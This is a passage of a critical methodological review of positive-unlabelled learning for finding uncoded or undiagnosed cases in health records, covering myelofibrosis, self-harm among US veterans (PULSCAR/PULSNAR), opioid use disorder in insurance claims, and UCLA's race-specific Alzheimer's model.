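In most rows, the PU versions found more of the known cases but raised many more false alarms. Sycz and colleagues concluded that the methods brought no practical benefit because hospitals could not have handled so many flagged patients. They preferred the ordinary LightGBM model and suggested that PU learning did not help because such a rare disease has few hidden cases.

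Lowering the cut-off would produce much of the Elkan–Noto effect. Dividing every score by c puts more patients above the same cut-off, so sensitivity rises and PPV falls. Average precision is a fairer comparison because it averages the PPV over all possible cut-offs and so depends only on the ranking. For LightGBM, it fell from 21% to 12% with Elkan–Noto and to 16% with spies. Dividing by a constant can't change the ranking, so something else must have caused the Elkan–Noto drop, possibly the loss of six of the 60 training cases. Chance may also have contributed, since the Elkan–Noto figure had a 95% interval from 2% to 22%.

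Every flagged patient in the comparison group also counts as a mistake in the table's PPVs, even if the patient really had myelofibrosis. Two panels of physicians reviewed 150 of these patients to see how many did. All three LightGBM versions had flagged 139 of them, and only the ordinary version had flagged the other 11. Five of the 139 had confirmed myelofibrosis, and none of the 11 did. Doctors had diagnosed all five independently of the model, but the patients had no code for the disease because the diagnosis came after the study's data ended, or because the code was missing or wrong.

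A bone marrow biopsy had already ruled out myelofibrosis in more than 40 of the others, although most of those patients had a related blood disease. More than 70 had never had the tests needed to confirm or rule out myelofibrosis. The reviewers rated ten of these untested patients as medium or high risk based on their records, and the expert in charge would have been comfortable inviting those ten for a follow-up visit.

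## Self-harm among US veterans: estimating how many cases the codes miss

The Elkan–Noto correction and the Penn method both assume that diagnosed patients are typical of everyone with the condition. This is implausible for self-harm, because an overdose treated in an emergency department is likely to produce a diagnosis code, while an attempt that a patient mentions to a psychiatrist years later may be recorded only as a sentence in the notes.

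*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many cases the codes miss at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health system for US veterans. The sample was a random quarter of the veterans with at least two years of records between October 1999 and August 2019, a total of 1,329,120 people. Of these, 24,625 (1.85%) had a code for intentional self-harm, a suicide attempt or a history of either, and are the labelled positives. The other 1,304,495 are unlabelled. The candidate features were age and 159,049 diagnoses, procedures and clinical observations, of which the model used 1,302.

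The study estimates whether a veteran has ever self-harmed, not whether they will in future. Most of the cases it can confirm are uncoded rather than undiagnosed, for several reasons. VHA hospitals receive funding per enrolled patient rather than per service, so they gain little from thorough coding. Coders must also record whether an injury or poisoning was intentional, and when the notes are unclear, they often enter it as an accident. VHA staff also report suicidal behaviour on standard note templates, so they may be well aware that a veteran without a code is at risk.

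### PULSCAR: the largest share that fits

The team used two algorithms that Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, had introduced. The simpler one, PULSCAR, assumes SCAR and estimates α, the hidden prevalence, in four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell labelled positives from unlabelled patients, and use cross-validation to give every patient a score between 0 and 1.
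2. Draw a smooth curve of how the scores are spread among the labelled positives, D₁, and another for the unlabelled patients, Dᵤ.
3. Multiply D₁ by a trial value of α and subtract it from Dᵤ. What remains should be the curve for patients without the disease.
4. Raise α until the remainder touches zero somewhere, and stop there.

The last step works because the unlabelled patients are a mixture of people with and without the disease. Neither group can contain a negative number of people, so α · D₁ can never exceed Dᵤ. The largest α that respects this at every score is

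α_max = min (Dᵤ / D₁).

Curves estimated from real data are noisy, so the program estimates this minimum indirectly. It tries values of α in steps of 0.0001 and picks the one at which the logarithm of the smallest gap between the two curves changes most abruptly.

Picking the largest value that fits relies again on the irreducibility assumption. The estimate is exact only if some range of scores contains only cases. If healthy patients appear at every score, PULSCAR counts some of them as cases, which is why Kumar and Lambert call the result an upper bound. In their simulations the excess was usually small. In one dataset with 10% hidden cases, for example, the estimate was 10.68%.

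### PULSNAR: one estimate for each cluster

PULSCAR errs in the other direction when the coded cases aren't typical of all cases. Suppose 100 patients have a code for self-harm and another 1,000 don't, though 100 of those 1,000 have harmed themselves. Some cases are overdoses, which doctors usually code, and others are minor injuries, which they usually don't. Suppose also that the classifier scores overdoses in one range and minor injuries in another, and that no other patients score in either range.

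| | Overdoses | Minor injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Coded patients | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Uncoded patients | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Dᵤ / D₁ | 2.5% | 40% |

PULSCAR uses the lower ratio and estimates that 2.5% of the uncoded patients, or 25 people, are hidden cases. The true number is 100. The estimate is too low because the lower ratio comes from the type that doctors code most reliably, and PULSCAR applies it to both types.

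PULSNAR handles each type on its own. If the coded overdoses are the only labelled positives, all of D₁ lies in their range of scores, and the ratio there is 2%. The same calculation for minor injuries gives 8%. The sum is 10%, or 100 people, which is correct. Nobody tells the program what the types are, so it has to find them:

1. Train a classifier on all labelled and unlabelled patients, and note how much each feature contributes.
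2. Sort the labelled positives into clusters with similar records, giving more weight to the features that contributed most. A statistical criterion sets the number of clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a new classifier on the positives in that cluster and all the unlabelled patients, and run PULSCAR on its scores.
4. Add up the estimates, α = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_k, where k is the number of clusters.

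Kumar and Lambert use "selected not at random", the phrase in PULSNAR's name, to mean that the labelling probability depends on patients' attributes. Bekker and colleagues call this selected at random (SAR). PULSNAR needs a rather strict version, in which SCAR holds inside every cluster. That is plausible if the clusters match distinct kinds of self-harm that doctors code at different rates, but less so if coding depends on severity, which varies by degrees. A cluster of overdoses would then still contain serious ones that doctors code and mild ones that they don't.

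PULSNAR needs coded examples of every kind of self-harm. If one kind never gets a code, the method will tend to underestimate α.

Kumar and Lambert's own tests suited PULSNAR well. In one set of simulations, the 2,000 labelled positives were split equally among five artificial subtypes, while the hidden cases contained those subtypes in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. PULSNAR found five or six clusters each time, and its estimates were close to the true values. PULSCAR and four older methods were wrong for some or all of the prevalences tested. The simulated patients belonged to five separate groups by design, but nobody knows whether people who harm themselves also fall into separate groups.

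PULSNAR can also count the same people twice. If all cases are of one type but PULSNAR splits the coded ones into two clusters, each cluster resembles every hidden case. With a true hidden prevalence of 10%, each cluster would give an estimate of 10%, and the sum would be 20%. Kumar and Lambert acknowledge this problem. Their rule for choosing the number of clusters always returns at least two, so a user has to know beforehand whether SCAR holds and choose the algorithm accordingly. They also report, as a preliminary finding, that when distinct subtypes do exist, a few extra clusters raise the estimate only slightly.

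PULSNAR also gives each unlabelled patient a probability. Within each cluster, it picks as many unlabelled patients as α implies, spread over the scores in the same way as the labelled positives, and gives them a positive pseudo-label. It then fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. A patient ends up with one probability per cluster, and the program combines them as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k).

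Small errors can build up here. A patient with a probability of 1% in each of 14 clusters gets a combined probability of 13%.

### Three estimates from the same records

Because so few veterans had a self-harm code, the team split those without one into groups about as large as the coded group. They ran each algorithm on each of these groups combined with all the coded veterans, then averaged the results. PULSNAR found 14 clusters.

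| | Hidden prevalence among uncoded veterans | Total prevalence | Share of cases with a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | – | 1.85% | – |
| PULSCAR | 1.65% | 3.47% | 53% |
| PULSNAR | 8.77% | 10.46% | 18% |
| PULSNAR, corrected by chart review | 6.18% | 7.91% | 23% |

Every row uses the same records and classifier. Under SCAR, the codes capture about half of all cases. If SCAR holds only within clusters, they capture fewer than a fifth, and the estimated number of uncoded cases rises from about 21,500 to about 114,400.

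Kumar and colleagues expected PULSCAR to give the lower figure because they did not believe SCAR held for self-harm, and the example of overdoses and minor injuries shows how that would happen. But double counting would also make PULSNAR's figure higher than PULSCAR's. If the 14 clusters had been indistinguishable, PULSNAR would have returned roughly 14 times PULSCAR's 1.65%, or 23%. Its actual estimate of 8.77% lies between those two figures, and the size of the gap is not enough to tell how much of it comes from real subtypes and how much from overlap between clusters.

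The paper cites studies in which about 6% to 16% of veterans had at some time injured themselves without suicidal intent. Both 7.91% and 10.46% fall within that range, so this earlier research does not settle the matter either. The range also excludes suicide attempts, which the VHA codes include.

### Reading 97 charts

To test PULSNAR's probabilities, the team read the full notes of 97 uncoded veterans. All uncoded veterans had probabilities between 1% and 98%, so the team divided that range into bands one percentage point wide and drew one veteran at random from each.

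Four medical informatics researchers searched each chart for a list of terms they had drawn up with a psychiatrist. Many charts ran to more than 500,000 lines, and each took a reviewer between 25 minutes and two hours. The researchers then went through the evidence for every case with the psychiatrist and agreed on a verdict. They found documented self-harm in 39 of the 97 charts.

Even with search tools and plenty of time, at least one of the four reviewers overlooked the evidence in 11 of the 39 positive charts. The reviewers also disagreed about definitions, most often over veterans who had punched a wall or a door without saying that they meant to hurt themselves. One reviewer counted many of these episodes and at first reached a total of 45. The final count of 39 uses a broad definition that can include punching objects. Reviewers generally classified remarks such as a patient saying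 he would drink himself to death as substance use, unless there had been a specific, deliberate act.

Kumar and colleagues drew one chart from each probability band from 1% to 97%, so about 48 of the 97 charts should have been positive if PULSNAR's probabilities were accurate. The actual count was nine lower, which shows that the probabilities were too high on average across the bands. Kumar and colleagues call this shortfall expected and desirable, because they designed PULSNAR to give an upper bound. But the shortfall is not evidence that 8.77% is an upper bound for the population, because the probabilities of charts drawn this way add up to about 48 for any model, whatever hidden prevalence it has estimated. In the methods paper, Kumar and Lambert had also said that PULSNAR, unlike PULSCAR, cannot guarantee an upper bound.

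The group had earlier interpreted the results more favourably. In *Improving the Detection of Behavioral Health Conditions Through Positive and Unlabeled Learning*, Kumar, Tsosie and Lambert (2023) reported the same prevalence of 10.46% and wrote that a review of 97 uncoded veterans' charts had confirmed "well-calibrated classification".

### The logit shift

The 2026 paper uses the charts to correct the probabilities. It converts each probability p to log-odds, or logit, which is log(p / (1 − p)), adds the same constant c to each, and converts them back. The team chose c = −0.54 so that the corrected probabilities of the 97 veterans added up to 39.

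Adding −0.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 0.58. This lowers a probability of 50% to 37%, one of 90% to 84%, and one of 10% to 6%, but leaves the veterans' ranking unchanged. The team applied the same shift to all 1,304,495 uncoded veterans and added up the adjusted probabilities, which gave an estimate of about 80,600 people, or 6.18% of the group.

The method is common in election research, where analysts know how many votes a party won in a district but not who cast them. Rosenman and Olivella (2021), in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*, prove that for large groups the shift very closely approximates each voter's exact probability given the known total. Their proof assumes that the original probabilities are sound and that the gap between the predicted and actual totals is due to chance. They warn that the shift cannot correct errors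 confined to one part of the electorate, such as a party's unexpectedly poor result among Hispanic voters. The analyst in their example also knows the total for the same people whose probabilities are being corrected, whereas the veterans study had the total for 97 people and applied the correction to 1.3 million others.

The team calculated a confidence interval by bootstrapping, resampling the 97 charts with replacement and solving for c again 100,000 times. The middle 95% of the values ran from −1.14 to −0.03, which puts the hidden prevalence between 4.1% and 8.74%, and the share of documented cases that have a code between 18% and 32%. This interval accounts for chance in which charts were sampled, but it assumes that the same shift applies to everyone.

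### Few charts where most veterans are

Kumar and colleagues compare the reviewers' verdicts with three levels of PULSNAR probability and give the results as percentages. The table below shows these results as numbers of charts. Its last two rows give the sum of the probabilities in each column before and after the shift.

| | Below 25% | 25% to 75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 24 | 50 | 23 |
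| All four reviewers found self-harm | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| No reviewer found self-harm | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Positive charts expected by PULSNAR | 3 | 25 | 20 |
| Expected after the shift | 2 | 19 | 18 |

The reviewers unanimously identified self-harm in 13% of the low-probability charts, 30% of the intermediate ones and 17% of the high-probability ones. After a final discussion, they classified 17 of the 27 disputed charts as positive. Even if those 17 included all 12 disputed charts in the high-probability group, that group would have 16 positives, fewer than the 20 PULSNAR predicted. In the low-probability group, PULSNAR predicted 3 positives and the reviewers found between 3 and 7.

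The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The model's AUC was 0.68. At a cut-off of 50%, its precision was 0.50 and its sensitivity (recall) was 0.62, which implies that 24 of the 48 charts above the cut-off and 15 of the 49 below it were positive. From PULSNAR's probabilities, the expected numbers were about 36 and 12. The probabilities were therefore much too high for charts above the cut-off and, if anything, slightly too low for those below it.

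A uniform shift lowers the probabilities in both halves. The shifted probabilities imply about 8 or 9 positive charts below the 50% mark, where the reviewers found 15. The total for the 97 charts is right only because probabilities in the upper half are still too high, which offsets those in the lower half that are now too low.

In the population the two errors do not balance, because most veterans have low probabilities. PULSNAR's average probability for uncoded veterans was at most 8.77%, so at least 65% of them, or about 850,000 people, must have had probabilities below 25%. This group is represented by 24 charts, because each probability band supplied one chart, however many veterans it contained. A simple random sample would have drawn most of its charts from the low end.

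A more flexible correction exists for probabilities that are too extreme. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), for instance, recalibrates its predictions with

logit(p_new) = a + b · logit(p).

The logit shift fixes b at 1. A b below 1 lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. A rough fit to the veterans study's published accuracy figures gives a b of 0.3 to 0.4. A veteran with a PULSNAR probability of 2% would then have a risk of about 12% to 16%, and the hidden prevalence would exceed the original 8.77%. This estimate is no better than 6.18%, because it extends a line fitted to 97 charts into bands with one chart each, but it makes it uncertain whether the correction should lower the original figure at all.

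Kumar and colleagues list applying results from 97 charts to the whole population among their limitations. In response to the modest AUC, they say that they aimed to estimate prevalence and that the reviewed charts were not a representative sample for measuring accuracy. The model used only codes, while the reviewers judged it by the notes, which hold different information. Some veterans had told a doctor about a suicide attempt from before they joined the VHA, and only the notes recorded it. Others had codes for poisonings, serious mental illness and substance use, but their notes did not mention self-harm.

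This is a reasonable defence of the AUC but a weaker one of the prevalence estimate. That estimate is a sum of individual probabilities, so it can only be right if those probabilities are right on average in the range where most veterans fall. The paper also recommends using PULSNAR to decide which records staff should read first, and the ranking matters a great deal for that purpose.

### What the notes cannot contain

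Chart review finds self-harm that a clinician recorded but nobody coded, though it misses self-harm that the patient never mentioned and overdoses mistaken for accidents. A laboratory test can still show whether a patient has a disease like primary aldosteronism, but for past self-harm the only other source is the patient. The study used records without names and contacted nobody, so no veteran received an assessment or treatment because of a high score.

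The corrected figure of 7.91% is therefore an estimate of documented self-harm. PULSNAR's original 10.46% is harder to interpret, because the model picks out patients whose codes resemble those of known cases, whether or not their notes mention self-harm. The difference between the two figures may include both real cases that nobody documented and false positives. Kumar and colleagues describe a high score in a patient whose notes don't mention self-harm as a desirable feature, because the model may have found an undocumented case. But the chart review could not test this view, since reviewers would find no mention of self-harm in the notes of either an undocumented case or a false positive.

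Using a different method, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2020) found far fewer missing cases in *Estimating the Number of Self-Harm Events Not Identified by Encounter Diagnoses*. They studied people at high risk of suicide in four US health systems, reading the notes from visits for injuries and poisonings coded as accidental, of undetermined intent or with no stated intent. Where the notes were clear enough to judge, 6% of the events coded as accidental were self-harm, as were 19% of those with undetermined intent and 15% of those with no stated intent. Adding all of these cases would raise the number of known self-harm events by only about 10%.

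The veterans study implies more than four documented cases for every coded one. Both results can be true because Simon and colleagues counted single events that had brought someone in for treatment, while the veterans study counted people with any mention of self-harm in up to 20 years of notes, including attempts from before they enrolled. The VHA also has its own reasons for coding less. Still, if miscoded injuries are as uncommon at the VHA as in those four systems, most of its uncoded cases must be past self-harm that patients described and clinicians recorded in the notes. A program that searches the notes would find these cases more directly than a model that uses only codes.

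### Opioid use disorder in insurance claims

The same group applied PULSNAR to data without notes. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues, 2025) used insurance claims from 2017 to 2021 for 3,342,044 Americans who had filled at least one opioid prescription. Of these, 45,019 (1.35%) had a code for opioid use disorder. PULSNAR found three clusters and estimated that 3.78% of the patients without a code also had the disorder. By this estimate, 5.08% of all the patients had the disorder, and 73.5% of those cases were uncoded.

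The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.76% to 3.80% for the hidden prevalence. The interval is narrow because it comes from running the method 40 times on the same patients, with different random divisions of the data. It shows that the program gives nearly the same answer each time, but it doesn't test whether the clusters overlap or whether SCAR holds within them. To support its estimate, the paper cites other studies that put the prevalence at 2% to 5%.

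How the researchers prepared the features may also have distorted the result. They used only diagnoses and drugs from before the first code for the disorder for coded patients, but the whole observation period for everyone else. In the resulting model, a Covid-19 vaccination was one of the strongest signs that a patient did not have the disorder. The researchers suggest that doctors missed more cases during the pandemic, when addiction care was harder to get. A simpler explanation is that patients diagnosed before the vaccines existed could not have a vaccination in the part of their record that was used. To that extent, the classifier was learning when a patient's record stopped, which makes hidden cases look less like coded ones than they are.

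Doctors probably already knew about some of the uncoded cases. Among patients prescribed buprenorphine, a drug for opioid use disorder that is also used for pain, 38% had a code and PULSNAR counted a further 38% as cases. Many of these additional patients may already have been in treatment. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, was another strong sign of a case, although people also obtain it to protect a relative. Without patients' notes, the researchers could not separate these groups.

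*Evaluating the Quality of Positive Unlabeled Learning Methods* (Kumar, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that uses only the labels, for conditions where nobody can check the unlabelled patients. Researchers remove the labels from some known cases and run the method again. If 1% of all patients lose their label, the estimated share of hidden cases should rise by one percentage point. Repeating this with different numbers of labels removed gives a line, which should have a slope of 1 if the method is unbiased. On simulated and benchmark data, PULSCAR came closer to that slope than three older methods.

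The estimate can still be wrong when the slope is 1. Suppose 50 healthy patients have records exactly like those of cases. PULSCAR counts them as cases both before and after labels are removed, so every estimate is 50 too high but the slope is still 1. Removing labels at random also creates hidden cases that are just like the coded ones, so the test cannot detect the error that PULSNAR was built to correct.

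## Alzheimer's disease at UCLA: model-assigned labels and separate thresholds by race

PULSNAR estimates the number of hidden cases from the records. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who took that number from population studies instead. They used a separate figure for each of four racial and ethnic groups to decide how many unlabelled patients to treat as cases.

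Doctors often miss Alzheimer's disease, and they seem to miss it more often in some groups. African Americans are almost twice as likely as non-Hispanic white people to have it, according to Tran and colleagues, but only 34% more likely to have a diagnosis in Medicare claims. A model that treats everyone without a diagnosis as healthy can learn this gap in diagnosis along with the signs of disease.

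The team used the records of 97,403 UCLA Health patients for training and testing. All were aged 65 to 90 at their last visit and had at least five years of records, with an average of at least one visit a year. The 4,250 patients with a code for Alzheimer's disease were the labelled positives, and the other 93,153 were unlabelled. The features were age, sex, race or ethnicity, several measures of healthcare use, and around 280 diagnoses associated with the Alzheimer's code. The team repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits into training, validation and test sets, and reported averages.

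### From two steps to four

The UCLA model extends a common approach called two-step PU learning. The first step selects reliable negatives, which are unlabelled patients so unlike the labelled ones that they are probably healthy. The second step trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled positives and the reliable negatives.

Bekker and Davis list about a dozen ways to find reliable negatives, including the spy method from the myelofibrosis study. Other methods choose patients farthest from any labelled case, or those with none of the features more common among labelled cases. *Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2024) describes a common further step, in which a classifier trained on the first reliable negatives scores the remaining unlabelled examples and adds the lowest scorers to the negatives.

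The UCLA version has four steps:

1. Train a logistic model to tell labelled from unlabelled patients. Unlabelled patients are reliable negatives if they score below nearly all labelled patients, were at least 70 at their last visit, and have no code for dementia, memory loss or a related problem.
2. Train a second model, a random forest, on the labelled positives and reliable negatives, and use it to score everyone else. Within each racial or ethnic group, give positive pseudo-labels to the highest scorers until the group reaches its assumed prevalence. Give negative pseudo-labels to patients who score below the group's highest-scoring reliable negative.
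3. Train the final model, made of boosted decision trees, on all the labelled and pseudo-labelled patients. Leave out the rest, about a fifth of the training set.
4. Choose a separate cut-off for each group, so that the number of patients flagged matches the number of hidden cases expected in that group.

The assumed prevalences in step 2 were 10% for white patients, 18.6% for African Americans, 14% for Hispanic patients and 7.4% for East Asians. Only 4% to 6% of each group had a code, so many of the positives came from pseudo-labels. The model needed about two pseudo-labelled patients for every labelled African American patient and slightly less than one for every labelled East Asian patient.

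In step 1, a single unusual patient could have greatly lowered the cut-off. To avoid this, the team repeatedly drew 500 labelled patients at random, noted the lowest score in each draw and averaged those scores. With about 3,400 labelled patients in a training set, this puts the cut-off near the seventh-lowest score.

### What makes a negative reliable

Step 1 assumes that the patients most likely to have the disease are also the most likely to have a diagnosis. He, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a method on this assumption in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*. They measure how clear a case is by the probabilistic gap, which is the chance that the patient has the disease minus the chance that they do not:

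Δ(x) = p(y=1|x) − p(y=0|x) = 2 · p(y=1|x) − 1.

Nobody can observe this gap, but a model trained on labels estimates a similar one,

Δ̃(x) = p(s=1|x) − p(s=0|x) = 2 · e(x) · p(y=1|x) − 1.

If the labelling probability e(x) rises with the risk of disease, the lowest scorers are still the least likely to be ill.

He and colleagues prove that, below a certain cut-off, every new negative label is the one an ideal classifier would assign. Many of these labels can still be wrong, because an ideal classifier labels a patient negative whenever the risk is below 50%. That includes everyone with a 40% risk, although four in ten of them are ill. The exact cut-off also depends on how often doctors diagnose borderline cases, which is unknown, so in practice the rule bases its cut-off on the lowest-scoring labelled patients.

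The assumption is reasonable when comparing patients with advanced and mild dementia, but harder to defend when comparing patients from different racial groups. Tran and colleagues attribute missed diagnoses partly to poor access to care and to doctors not following up complaints from underrepresented patients. An African American patient could therefore have a higher risk than a white patient but a lower chance of a diagnosis, like Ann and Ben in the earlier example. Step 1 applies one cut-off to everyone, so a group with many missed diagnoses may contribute more hidden cases to the reliable negatives.

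Such mistakes are a known weakness of two-step methods. *A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels* (2021) attributes the poor results of early two-step methods to supposed negatives that were actually positive. In *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise a method that treats all unlabelled examples in a certain range of scores as negatives, because its performance can suffer if some of them are positive.

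One of the UCLA authors checked the reliable negatives by reading the diagnoses and medications of 100 of them. None took a dementia drug, and one had a code for memory loss. But the selection rule was meant to exclude patients with such codes, so the review mainly confirms that the rule worked. It could not detect dementia that no doctor had noticed, because it covered only diagnoses and medications.

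### How pseudo-label errors reinforce themselves

In self-training, a common form of semi-supervised learning, a model labels the examples it is most confident about, trains again with those labels included, and repeats the process. If it wrongly labels a patient as healthy, the next version is trained on that error and gives patients with similar records lower scores. Some of those scores are then low enough that the model labels those patients healthy too.

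The UCLA method uses three models in sequence instead of a repeating loop, but errors can still grow from one model to the next. Suppose that 600 of 2,000 patients have Alzheimer's disease and that the researchers know the prevalence is 30%.

| | Memory-loss code | No memory-loss code |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 100 |
| Labelled positives | 200 | 10 |
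| Reliable negatives | 0 | 600 |
| Positive pseudo-labels | 390 | 0 |
| Negative pseudo-labels | 0 | 390 |
| Positives in the final training set | 590 of 590 | 10 of 1,000 |

The rule in step 1 excludes anyone with a memory-loss code from the reliable negatives. The second model therefore trains on data in which everyone with the code has the disease, and almost nobody without it does. All 390 positive pseudo-labels go to patients with the code, although on average 244 of those patients are healthy. The 990 patients with negative labels include 90 who are ill.

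The final model estimates the risk at nearly 100% for patients with the code, when it is really 50%, and at 1% for patients without it, when it is really 10%. The total number of positives is exactly right, so knowing the prevalence does not prevent this error.

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for a network's tendency to fit its own wrong predictions. *FlexSSL* (2023) tracked the accuracy of pseudo-labels through rounds of self-training. Accuracy started high when most of the true labels were available, then fluctuated and fell as more doubtful pseudo-labels came in; with few true labels, it rose slowly but stayed low. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias grows abruptly as the number of true labels shrinks, and that correct labels help most early in training.

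The errors also tend to accumulate in groups where a model is already inaccurate. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) showed this with photographs in *The Rich Get Richer*. They trained a semi-supervised model on 25 labelled images of each of ten kinds of object, along with many unlabelled ones. Accuracy for cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy for dogs started low and stayed low. When some classes had fewer labels, accuracy for dogs fell below its starting level. They argue that a group with low initial accuracy gets worse pseudo-labels, which then push the model towards wrong predictions.

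This is a concern for a model meant to reduce racial gaps in diagnosis. The UCLA method sets a prevalence for each group, which ensures that underdiagnosed groups get enough positive pseudo-labels but can't ensure that the labels go to patients who have the disease.

### Higher sensitivity, and more patients flagged

Nobody knew which unlabelled patients had Alzheimer's disease, so the team tested the model against proxy labels. An unlabelled patient counted as a case if their record contained a code for unspecified, vascular, Lewy body or frontotemporal dementia, mild cognitive impairment or memory loss, or if it listed a dementia drug such as donepezil. All other unlabelled patients counted as healthy.

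The team compared the model with two supervised models that treated every unlabelled patient as healthy during training. One used only demographics and codes for diabetes, high cholesterol and high blood pressure, while the other used all the features. The table gives sensitivity followed by PPV.

| | Risk factors only | All features, supervised | UCLA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45%, 30% | 45%, 86% | 80%, 80% |
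| African American | 53%, 32% | 51%, 83% | 81%, 79% |
| Hispanic | 44%, 29% | 52%, 77% | 77%, 77% |
| East Asian | 42%, 32% | 39%, 88% | 77%, 77% |

In every group, the UCLA model's sensitivity almost equals its PPV because the cut-off in step 4 makes the number of flagged patients match the number of proxy cases. Both measures therefore divide the same number of correct flags by nearly the same total.

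The UCLA model's sensitivity was 25 to 38 percentage points higher than that of the supervised model with all the features, and its PPV was up to 11 points lower. Some of the gain in sensitivity comes from flagging more people. In an average test set, the UCLA model flagged 1,423 patients and the supervised model flagged 768. When the team applied the step 4 cut-off to the supervised model, that model's sensitivity rose to between 57% and 62%.

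The remaining gap of about 20 points reflects better ranking of the proxy cases, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.95, compared with 0.79 to 0.82. Pseudo-labels may not account for all of this improvement, because the UCLA model's final stage used boosted trees, which the team chose for their performance on the proxy labels, while both comparison models were logistic. The team also compared the model with a two-step version that stopped after the second classifier. The full version had a higher PPV and sensitivity in three of the groups, but its sensitivity for East Asian patients was not significantly different.

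To measure fairness, Tran and colleagues compared each of the other groups with white patients on sensitivity, specificity, PPV and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The fifth measure, group benefit equality, is the number of labelled and flagged patients divided by the number of labelled patients and proxy cases, and should equal 1. The UCLA model had the smallest total difference across the five measures. But its cut-offs were chosen to make group benefit equality equal 1, while the comparison models used a different rule. Their total differences also fell when they were given the same kind of cut-off.

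The team also changed test patients' recorded race without changing their other features. The UCLA model's sensitivity shifted by at most 3%, and the comparison models' by up to 10%. The UCLA model therefore depends little on recorded race itself.

UCLA Health's *How AI is finding Alzheimer's in the patients most often missed*, a 2026 newsletter article, says that other tools missed cases in non-white patients "far more frequently". The study's two comparison models do not support this for African American patients, for whom sensitivity was 6 to 8 points higher than for white patients. Both models had lower sensitivity for East Asian patients than for white patients.

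### A test built from the same codes as the model

A proxy case is someone whose medical record already shows a cognitive problem. If a patient takes donepezil, a doctor has usually recognised dementia. A code for vascular dementia records a diagnosis of a disease other than Alzheimer's, and that diagnosis may be correct. A memory-loss code records a symptom with many possible causes.

Patients whose dementia has left no such trace have the most to gain from a screening programme, but the test can't measure whether the model finds them. It counts a false positive if the model flags one of them and a correct negative if the model misses one. UCLA nevertheless tells the public that the tool can detect "up to 80% of undiagnosed Alzheimer's cases".

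Most of the codes that define a proxy case were also available to the model as features. The team removed the codes for Alzheimer's disease but kept those for other dementias and for memory loss. Dementia codes were the most important feature in the final model, with a score of 0.96, followed by memory loss at 0.64 and altered mental status at 0.29. Abnormal gait, the highest-scoring feature outside the group of mental disorders, scored 0.02. Four of the top 20 features overlapped directly with the proxy list.

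A database search for the listed codes and drugs would have a sensitivity and PPV of 100% on this test, because the list defines a case. The UCLA model's 80% therefore measures how closely it matches the results of that search. It is only weak evidence of how well the model finds Alzheimer's disease in people whose records contain none of those codes or drugs.

The overlap also gives the UCLA model an advantage over the supervised models. About 14,000 of the unlabelled patients were proxy cases, and the supervised models trained on such patients as healthy examples. The UCLA rule kept patients with dementia or memory-loss codes out of the reliable negatives, so the second UCLA model learned to treat those codes as signs of disease. That model would score higher than the supervised models when the same codes are counted as disease, even if many of the patients did not have Alzheimer's. If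 the memory-loss code were the only proxy, the model in the example of 2,000 patients would get a perfect score despite being badly wrong about everyone's risk.

Tran and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the list by removing items, setting new cut-offs and scoring the model again. For most items, sensitivity stayed at 75–81% and PPV at 76–82%. Removing the main code for unspecified dementia lowered PPV to 72–76%. Removing the memory-loss code lowered PPV to 53–67% and sensitivity to 59–68%.

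The memory-loss code was the only evidence of disease for 44.6% of the proxy cases. Few patients depended on any one of the other items, so the model's stability in the other tests is unsurprising. The paper describes the model as generally robust and calls the removal of the memory-loss code an extreme circumstance. But memory loss is among the weakest evidence on the list, so it is one of the first items a cautious clinician would question.

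The search for signs specific to undiagnosed patients has a similar problem. The researchers mapped the patients in one test set by the model's top 20 features, then picked out proxy cases that the model had flagged but that lay away from the labelled patients on the map. This subset had fewer neurological codes than the labelled patients and more codes for palpitations, abnormal immune tests and cancer screening. Because the researchers selected these patients for having different features, some differences were certain to appear. UCLA Health's December 2025 press release, *Researchers develop AI tool to identify undiagnosed Alzheimer's cases while reducing disparities*, nonetheless mentions palpitations as a pattern that may signal undiagnosed cases.

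### Two prevalences for one disease

The model is trained with an assumed Alzheimer's disease prevalence of 10% among white patients, but its cut-off is based on about 18.7%. The first figure comes from a long-running study of older people in Chicago, adjusted to the US population. The second is the share of white UCLA patients who either had an Alzheimer's code or were proxy cases. Because the second figure includes other dementias and memory complaints, the two do not measure the same condition.

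If the training figures are right, they limit how many flagged patients can have Alzheimer's. The figures in this table are per 1,000 patients in each group, except in the last row.

| | White | African American | Hispanic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled patients | 43 | 58 | 43 | 39 |
| Patients with the disease, as assumed in training | 100 | 186 | 140 | 74 |
| Labelled patients and proxy cases | 187 | 215 | 183 | 194 |
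| Flagged by the model | 144 | 162 | 142 | 154 |
| Hidden cases, by the training assumption | 57 | 128 | 97 | 35 |
| Highest possible PPV | 40% | 79% | 68% | 23% |

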